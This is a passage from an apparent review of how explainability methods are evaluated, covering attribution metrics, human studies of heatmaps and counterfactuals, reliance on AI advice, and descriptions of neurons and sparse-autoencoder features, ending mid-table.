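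Results for the ResNet-50 network show that a single metric can be misleading. A map of random numbers had a deletion drop of 0.599, close to Grad-CAM's 0.628 and not far below Integrated Gradients' 0.709. Deleting scattered pixels probably ruins a picture whether or not those pixels matter. The deletion gap corrects for this, but it also reverses the order of the two real methods. It is 0.008 for the random map, 0.424 for Grad-CAM and 0.377 for Integrated Gradients.

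Consensus has a different weakness. If most wolf classifiers rely on the animal and one relies on snow, a correct map of that one will differ from the average and get a low score, even though it is the explanation a developer most needs to see.

Even a single kind of metric can rank methods differently when its settings change. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found this when it compared eight methods on six model architectures and four datasets by deleting the most or the least relevant parts first. A method reported as scoring best may therefore not score best under a different metric or different settings.

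### An experiment with known correctness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided choosing a metric by setting how correct each explanation would be. Their 200 participants looked at curves that moved up and down at random. The researchers had added either a peak or a valley to each curve, at a random place and covering 15% of its length. Curves with an added peak belonged to class A, and those with an added valley to class B. Participants believed that an AI classified the curves, but there was no real model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly.

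A heatmap over the curve marked the part that supposedly determined the AI's decision. One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature. The curves already had peaks and valleys of their own, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. Even a correctly placed heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where the added feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

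Each person predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves with feedback, then of another 20 without it. They also described the pattern they thought the AI was using. The accuracy figures below are for the 20 curves without feedback.

| Correctness of heatmaps | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
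| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with perfect ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. A 15-point drop in correctness may therefore lead users to make about three more wrong predictions in 20, or it may have no effect.

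Participants' accuracy was only .019 lower with 55% correctness than with 70%, and a statistical test ruled out a fall of .10 or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of correctness below which further errors do no more harm. But the group with 70% correctness had an accuracy of .544, only .044 above chance, so a further fall of .10 was hardly possible.

A floor at chance accuracy explains the results at least as well as a threshold. A straight line from .690 at 100% to .544 at 70% passes through .617 at 85%, close to the observed .625. Extended to 55%, the line would reach .471, which is below chance, so accuracy should level off near .50, as it did. The spread of scores also fits a floor, since the standard deviation would be about .112 if everyone guessed on 20 curves, only slightly less than in the two lowest groups. The experiment shows that more correct explanations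 can help people, but the plateau is not evidence that people tolerate errors up to some level or that errors stop mattering beyond it. An easier task, in which people still predicted well at 70%, could distinguish a floor from a threshold.

Because every group saw heatmaps, the study also can't show whether the worst ones misled people or merely failed to help.

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Twelve of those 23 named the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule, or they may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Across all groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. They may have had trouble understanding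 what a heatmap is for.

Participants were poor judges of how well they could predict the AI's decisions. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of the group at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, where hardly anyone could predict its decisions. Correlations between participants' ratings and their accuracy were .28 to .43 with perfect heatmaps and mostly near zero in the other groups. This is unsurprising in the two lowest groups, where participants were mostly guessing and differences in their accuracy were mostly luck. The near-zero correlations at 85% correctness are more informative, because some people in that group did predict well.

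### Saliency maps and what people do with them

Baer and colleagues studied one artificial kind of error. Real methods can err in other ways, for example by scattering importance over irrelevant pixels. Studies of real methods are more realistic, but the maps they compare also differ in appearance and complexity, so it is harder to tell which difference affected people.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing more, and each of the others saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM map, a map from another attribution method (Extremal Perturbation), the three most similar training photos with the predicted label, or a control map. The control map came from a program that highlights the most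 eye-catching object without using the classifier.

| Shown with label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages include photos that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. On everyday categories, people did not perform significantly differently with the attribution maps than with the control map, so seeing which parts of a photo the classifier used gave them little help in judging its answer. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photos made people significantly worse at this task.

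The researchers then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores: the pointing game, IoU, and whether a box around the highlighted area sufficiently overlapped the annotators' box around the object. The correlations were at most .22 for Grad-CAM on everyday categories and between −.12 and .07 for the other combinations of method and dataset.

These low correlations are weaker evidence against automatic metrics in general than they seem. All three scores measure agreement with human annotators, not faithfulness to the classifier. The comparison also used only photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, because annotators' boxes mark the true object. "Yes" was therefore always the right answer, so people's accuracy was just how often they accepted the label, and the comparison could not show whether a map helped them catch mistakes.

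*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of metrics and a task closer to understanding a model. Its 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 object classes, they saw three photos with saliency maps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that class. They also predicted which of six further photos it would classify correctly. Each person saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation.

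People who saw Grad-CAM maps misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Grad-CAM's advantage over both was small but statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Yet Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven automatic metrics, including deletion, and Grad-CAM on only two.

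The method with the best automatic scores is thus the one that failed the original randomisation test. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That suggestion looks unwise given the randomisation results, because an auditor needs a map that would change if the model had learned something different.

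Grad-CAM may have done better with people partly because of how the researchers displayed its maps. They laid them over a clearly visible copy of the photo, whereas LIME's maps showed the photo only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's did not show it at all. Everyone could see the original photo above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two by eye.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates when maps had better scores. They describe many of the associations as counterintuitive, but at least one may come from reading a metric backwards. They treat a low "sparseness" score as the sign of a concise map. However, they computed it with a toolkit called Quantus, which uses the Gini index for this metric, according to its description on PyPI, a public software index. The Gini index measures concentration, and DEEL-AI's documentation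 for a similar metric confirms that higher values mean sparser maps. If Quantus worked as described, people who saw LIME or Guided Backpropagation maps made better estimates when the maps were more concise, as the researchers had expected. Guided Backpropagation would also score best on five of the seven metrics instead of four, which would sharpen the contrast with people's results.

The other associations are also uncertain, because there were only 12 classes and so each metric had only 12 different values per method, however many people took part. Some classes may have been easier to judge, for instance because the classifier's accuracy on them was close to what most people would guess anyway. Deletion and a localisation metric each still had the expected association for two of the three methods, so they are reasonable candidates for a larger test.

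### Counterfactuals and what people think of them

Liedeker and colleagues compared metrics with people's opinions rather than their performance. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom was poisonous, a person's level of obesity, and whether a patient had heart disease. They then used a single method to generate counterfactual explanations and chose 85 that covered a range of metric values. Each explanation was a table of the original and changed features with a short description.

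The final sample contained 167 people, who each rated 12 explanations. This gave an average of 23.6 sets of ratings per explanation. Participants answered five questions: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers to these questions went together closely, so the researchers averaged them into a combined score. Besides sparsity and proximity, they calculated five metrics:

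- closeness, the distance from the changed input to similar examples in the training data
- diversity, how independent the changed features are of each other
- oracle score, how strongly two separately trained models assign the changed input to the intended class
- trust score, how much nearer the changed input is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other
- completeness, how much the changes involve the features that matter most to the model, according to SHAP.

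Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a noteworthy correlation with the combined rating, at .307. That accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below .10 in absolute value.

These overall figures combine three datasets with different patterns. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −.38 to −.64. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings, from .37 to .52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Pooling the data cancels out opposite correlations, such as those for diversity in the mushroom and obesity datasets.

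It is unclear which explanations people preferred. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that participants liked fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This would follow if higher numbers meant better ratings, but the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing them. The published averages also seem to use the original scale, on which the lowest average, 1.87 for understandability, means that people mostly found the explanations understandable. If the correlations use the same numbers, participants had the opposite preferences on both datasets, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. The correlations are equally strong, and change sign between datasets, whichever way the answers were coded.

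With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .50 or larger. The researchers defend this by arguing that a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human ratings. That is reasonable if the goal is replacement, but a metric with a correlation of .35 could still help discard the worst of a thousand candidate explanations, and this study could easily have missed a correlation of that size.

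Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating each time. This is weak evidence against the metrics, because a model with up to seven inputs fitted to only 20 to 24 explanations would often fail even if the metrics were informative.

### Why scores and people disagree

Automatic metrics and human studies sometimes measure different things, and then they should disagree. A faithful map of the snow classifier should get a good deletion score even if viewers find it strange or can't use it. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for, which undermines attempts to evaluate them. The practitioners whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed likewise stressed that a good explanation has no single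 definition. Even the combined rating in the counterfactual study includes a question about the accuracy of the model's prediction, which no measure of the explanation should be expected to capture. When scores and people disagree for this reason, neither result is wrong, and a researcher who cares about both qualities has to measure both.

Another possibility is that the explanations are too similar to reveal a relationship. In *M4*, the three attribution methods tested on ResNet-50 scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on planted patches, so that metric could hardly predict any difference between them. Baer and colleagues would have found almost no effect of correctness if they had compared only heatmaps that were 55% and 70% correct, but between 70% and 100% they found a difference of .146. Liedeker and colleagues' counterfactuals all came from one method, and their combined ratings had a standard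 deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. A wider mix, including some plainly bad explanations, might have produced stronger correlations.

Human results also contain noise, which weakens any correlation with them. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between explanations instead of differences between raters or chance. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

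$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Liedeker and colleagues report that agreement between individual raters was low but give no figure. Suppose that the reliability of one rating was .10. An average of 23 ratings then has a reliability of 2.3 / 3.2, or about .72. Even a metric that perfectly tracked the real differences could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{.72}$, or about .85, with these averages. Every weaker correlation shrinks in the same proportion:

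| Ratings per explanation | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation | A true correlation of .50 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .18 | .43 | .21 |
| 23 | .72 | .85 | .42 |

On this assumption, noise cannot explain why six of the seven overall correlations in the counterfactual study were close to zero. But noise does make the results for single datasets less conclusive. A true correlation of .50 would appear as .42, and with 25 or 30 explanations the researchers would fail to detect it about 40% of the time.

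Noise matters more in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where as few as two people saw some combinations of photo and explanation. If one person's answer had the same reliability of .10, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .21, close to the correlation they found for Grad-CAM on everyday categories. That result is compatible with a moderately useful metric. The other correlations, from −.12 to .07, are harder to explain by noise.

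Collecting more ratings per explanation raises the highest correlation a metric can show with human ratings, but adding explanations can be a better use of the same effort. Liedeker and colleagues collected 2,004 sets of ratings for 85 explanations. Collecting ten ratings for each of 200 explanations would take about as much work. A true correlation of .50 would then appear as .36, but it would be easier to distinguish from zero because chance affects a correlation less when there are more explanations.

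## Do people who like an explanation also decide better with it?

Results from studies with people can conflict with each other and with automatic metrics, partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Liedeker and colleagues asked people what they thought of counterfactual explanations, and Baer and colleagues tested how well people predicted an AI's answers. Neither group tested whether people made better decisions of their own, which is the usual reason for showing explanations to a doctor or a loan officer. Opinions are easier to collect than decisions, since a questionnaire takes a minute and needs no list of correct answers. Researchers could therefore save time by asking for opinions if explanations that people liked also improved their decisions.

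### Satisfaction, trust, reliance and performance

Suppose biologists sort photos of wolves and huskies using a classifier that suggests a label and explains it. Satisfaction is how good the biologists find the explanations. Trust is their belief that the classifier will get the label right. Reliance is how they act on the suggestions, by accepting or rejecting them. It is appropriate if they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Performance is how often the final label is correct.

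Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust by asking people about them. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a well-known questionnaire by Robert Hoffman and others, people rate their agreement with statements such as that an explanation is satisfying or has sufficient detail. The scale lacks a thorough psychometric validation, which would test whether its items measure one quality and whether its scores are reliable and relate to other measurements as they should. Even a validated scale would measure only how satisfied people are with an explanation, not how well they decide with it.

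In the following made-up example, the biologists label 100 photos, and the classifier's suggestion is right for 80 of them. There are only two labels, so a biologist who rejects a wrong suggestion picks the correct label.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Right suggestions accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
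| Correct final labels, out of 100 | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the biologists trust the classifier more and accept 76 suggestions instead of 68. But they accept four more right suggestions and four more wrong ones, so their performance doesn't change. If $p$ is the share of suggestions that are right, and people accept a share $a_R$ of the right ones and $a_W$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

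Accuracy can also rise even if people are no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose the screen displayed the slogan "This system is reliable" instead of explanations, and the biologists' acceptance rate rose by ten percentage points for both right and wrong suggestions. They would label 78 photos correctly, because the classifier is usually right. If they accepted every suggestion, they would label 80 correctly.

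A further complication is that people sometimes agree with the AI by coincidence. A biologist who would have called a certain husky a wolf anyway is not misled when the classifier also suggests "wolf". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and describe two measures that avoid this problem by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice:

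$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

If a biologist mislabels 20 photos that the classifier labels correctly, then corrects 12 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%. If the biologist correctly labels 10 photos that the classifier mislabels, then keeps 7 of those answers, relative self-reliance is 70%.

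### When people can see how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first large studies to separate these outcomes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount of money and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model.

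In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Their guesses were most accurate when they could see how the two-feature model worked. They were also more confident in its predictions than in those of the eight-feature model with hidden workings, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than with the hidden eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

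The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this rule corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted participants from the odd layout, and two later experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings nearly disappeared.

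These results also affect how to read other studies. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 ask participants to decide before they see the AI's advice, because researchers need that initial decision to calculate relative reliance. But deciding first may make people better at spotting bad advice. Such studies could therefore overestimate how well people spot it in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

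### Preferences that reversed

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the same two types of explanation in two tasks. Participants saw photos of meals, and an AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the photos, for instance by having it mistake apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

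In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, a forward simulation task. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether the meal was above the limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw the advice alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Accuracy when predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
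| Trust when deciding (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when deciding, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when deciding, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. The prediction task alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of which explanations people prefer when making decisions. It also showed no difference in accuracy between the two, although the similar plates made it much easier to notice bad advice in the decision task. The researchers think this is because predicting the AI's answer requires studying its explanation, whereas a person making a decision can simply accept the advice.

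Buçinca and colleagues conclude that preference and trust did not predict performance. That is right for cases where the AI was wrong, but the participants' preference was not clearly a mistake. Overall accuracy was about the same with both types of explanation, since the AI was right three times out of four. Which type is better for decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the figures in the table, the ingredient lists would give higher overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, because their small advantage on right advice would then outweigh their large disadvantage on wrong advice. This threshold is only an illustration, because the small advantage was not statistically significant.

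Explanations of either type raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%. This gain is less certain than the reported p-value of .02 suggests, because the comparison group had only 19 people and the test apparently treated each person's 24 answers as independent. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and reported the same main results.

In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them, like the people in the prediction task, preferred the similar plates. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations.

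### More agreement, same accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined earlier studies reporting that explanations improve decisions and found that the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone identified 51.1% correctly, people with an AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. The help made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting everything the AI suggested. Such results don't show that explanations help people recognise bad advice.

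Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's suggested answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. Participants judging reviews learned after each one whether they had been right. They earned five cents for every correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

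On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the suggested answer, 88%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on this task or the other two.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's suggested answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers summarise this by saying that explanations led people to accept the AI's answers more often, whether or not they were correct. The book reviews were an exception, because people were about 5% more accurate with explanations even when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were ones that people found easy to spot.

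The same experiment directly tested whether liking an explanation goes with better decisions. Some participants saw explanations written by a person, which gave reasons for the suggested answer when the AI was confident and for the two most likely answers when it was not. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on the book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the logic questions. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

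The researchers did not test the ratings for statistical significance, but the gap is large and appears on every task. People may still have had good reasons for their ratings. Some wrote that they used the highlights to read the reviews faster, and an explanation that saves time without reducing accuracy is useful. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it cannot show how much of the satisfaction came from such benefits.

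### Catching the AI's mistakes

Explanations improve reliance only if people can tell from them when to reject the AI's advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examined how people do this. Its 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud as they judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or, from a short biography, what a person's profession was. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI that was right on 10 of them. For half of the cases they saw LIME's scores for each feature, and for the other half the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

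People overrode the AI for three kinds of reason. Some had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the AI's suggestion. Some thought the explanation weighted the wrong features, and others saw signs that the case was beyond the AI's abilities. The LIME scores tended to interrupt this reasoning. One participant said that the highlighted words made them "think less", and another skimmed the colours instead of reading the biography. Similar cases made it easier to form an opinion first and then check it.

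With the LIME scores, participants did no better than they had alone and accepted too many wrong suggestions. With similar cases, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. But the similar cases came with true answers, which are evidence about the task as well as about the AI. Copying the true answer of the most similar person would be right 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions, close to the AI's 62.5% on the selected cases, so participants had a second source of advice about as accurate as the AI. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the over-reliance came from the LIME scores or from the advice itself. If thinking aloud makes people study explanations more carefully, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect, similar cases might help less in normal use. The similar photos that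 Nguyen and colleagues tested made people worse at judging a classifier's labels for dog breeds.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on a task with an objectively right answer. Its 139 participants saw a photo, its true label and an explanation, but not the classifier's output, and judged whether the classifier had been right. The classifier was right half of the time. Five of the methods produced heatmaps, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The sixth showed how confident the classifier was in its three most likely answers.

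The table shows how often people judged the classifier to be right.

| Explanation | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 75.2% | 35.6% | 39.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 20.5 |
| LRP | 74.8% | 58.3% | 16.5 |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 11.6 |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 6.5 |

People who saw SHAP maps recognised 78.1% of the AI's errors, but they also judged two thirds of its correct outputs to be wrong. Labarta and colleagues conclude from the first result that SHAP was by far the best method for helping people question an AI's decisions. However, SHAP mostly made people doubt the AI's outputs whether or not they were correct, while Grad-CAM mostly made people accept them. The last column is a better guide because it shows how well people distinguished correct outputs from wrong ones. By that measure,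 showing the AI's confidence helped nearly twice as much as the best heatmap. This fits the finding that, on the review and logic tasks, explanations gave no further benefit when people could already see the AI's confidence.

The researchers compared each method with random guessing, not with people who saw only the photo and its label. People without an explanation might also beat chance, for example by noticing that an object is small or partly hidden. The 53% accuracy with Integrated Gradients may therefore be no better than what people would achieve without it.

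A developer faces a harder version of this problem if a model gives right answers for a bad reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes, and kept the model if it then switched to the class linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

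They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants saw a SmoothGrad map, concept scores, the training images that most influenced the output, or no explanation. Some were also warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect that a model relied on a shortcut. With the warning, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

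This seems to conflict with the original wolf experiment, in which nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing explanations, but the snow was visible in those images. When a developer inspects X-rays without the hospital tag, no map can highlight it. When Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of such images from models with and without the shortcut, they could not reliably tell the models apart. Attribution maps could also falsely suggest that a normal model used the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, but someone would still have to notice the difference and understand what it means.

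### Experts and real tasks

Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional knowledge of the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used lay people, and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Professionals may respond differently. Chen and colleagues cite a child welfare study in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores closely, while senior caseworkers investigated further on their own.

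*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes EXMOS, a 2024 study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model by changing its training data. One dashboard showed the properties of the data and any problems with their quality, another showed which features mattered to the model and gave simple rules that approximated it, and a third combined both. After retraining, the models from the group with the combined dashboard were significantly more accurate than those from the other two groups. This is evidence about performance in work that needs medical knowledge, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the dashboards. But the differences were small, and because every group had explanations, the study doesn't show how much any of the dashboards helped.

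The clearest success with professionals involves heatmaps (saliency maps) for factory inspectors. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments in which these maps improved the work of experts who looked for manufacturing defects or read medical images. One of the texts shown to the paper's own participants reports that the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faultless products) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. Saliency maps suit this task unusually well because they show inspectors where the suspected fault is, so inspectors can quickly check the AI's suggestion by looking there to see whether a part is missing. By contrast, a reader of highlighted words in a beer review still has to judge the whole review.

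Truss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, that found that explanations improve performance. How much this shows depends on whether people given explanations were compared with people who had only the AI's advice or with people who had no AI. In the experiment with meals, accuracy was 46% without an AI, 68% with its advice and 74% with advice and explanations. Comparing the first and last figures would suggest that explanations added 28 points, but 22 of those points came with the advice alone. The same question arises with recent work Truss and colleagues describe, in which a language model's written explanations improved radiologists' diagnoses, because the comparison was with radiologists who had no help from the model.

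The newer review by Raees and Papangelis counts results instead of combining effect sizes, so it gives small experiments as much weight as large ones and can't show how big the effects are. In seven experiments, a change to the AI system or the task improved appropriate reliance. In five it made reliance worse, and in six it had no clear effect. The review lists explanations based on features or similar cases under "no effect". The most consistent improvements came from measures that make people think, such as having them decide first or giving them a second opinion. The results suggest that adding an explanation doesn't reliably improve decisions.

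### Where ratings are the right measure

Researchers who want to know what people think have to ask them. Liao and colleagues consider questionnaires suitable for qualities that depend on the reader, such as whether an explanation agrees with what the reader already knows. They also want researchers to use people's responses or behaviour to measure how easy an explanation is to understand, such as how quickly and correctly people understand it.

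People can feel that they understand an AI when they don't, as Baer and colleagues found. Truss and colleagues measured only the feeling. In August 2026 they showed 128 people seven charts or maps from five kinds of explainability method, once alone and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol describing how to read them. With the texts, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. This is good evidence that the texts made the charts seem clearer, which matters to a company whose managers ignore charts they can't read. A few questions about each chart, such as whether a higher age raises the predicted risk, would have shown whether people also read the charts correctly.

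The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The researchers told the language model to support the idea of people and AI working together, and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Participants therefore read in the text about product defects that heatmaps had made inspectors much more accurate. They did not have this information when they saw the map alone, so some of their extra trust may have come from a favourable report about the technology. The study also did not vary whether the predictions were right, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful explanations that revealed the bias did.

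Ratings are more informative when an explanation works only if people act on it. A rejected loan applicant gains nothing from good advice that seems too difficult to follow. Kenny and colleagues score such advice by

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Follows} \times \text{Benefit}\big]$$

where Follows is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people. If advice worth $1,000 persuades 20% of applicants, its average value is $200. If advice worth $600 persuades 50%, its average value is $300. A rating of how willing people are to follow the advice can help estimate the first factor, although people don't always do what they intend. It contributes nothing to the second, which depends on what the lender's model would do after the applicant had followed the advice.

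If people can stop using a tool, its evaluation needs to measure both how well they decide with it and whether they like it. Chen and colleagues report that requiring people to slow down and think improved their reliance on AI advice but made the experience less pleasant. A hospital that chose a system by its ratings would probably reject this feature. But if doctors disliked the feature enough to switch the system off, the better decisions in the experiment would not carry over to their patients.

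## How should people judge descriptions of a network's internal parts?

A description of one neuron, such as "responds to white ground", seldom directly helps anyone make a decision. But it is easier to test than most other explanations, because it is a claim about when the neuron's activation will be high, and a program can compute that activation for any input. People only have to judge whether an input fits the description.

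### How a neuron gets its description

A neuron's activation is the number it computes for an input. To describe a neuron in an image network, researchers usually run thousands of images through the network, collect the ones that produce the neuron's highest activations, and ask a person or a model what those images have in common.

Some neurons respond to unrelated things. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) shows one that activates for both trains and invertebrates. Many researchers therefore describe the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a second network that represents a whole layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

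When the network is a language model, another language model normally writes the descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 described each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most. Writing descriptions of 540 features cost about $5, while checking them cost about $45, even with automatic scoring.

### Why the strongest inputs are not enough

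In the usual human test, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. It doesn't measure precision, the share of inputs matching the description that activate the neuron.

Their example uses six photos, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only for the pets.

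| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

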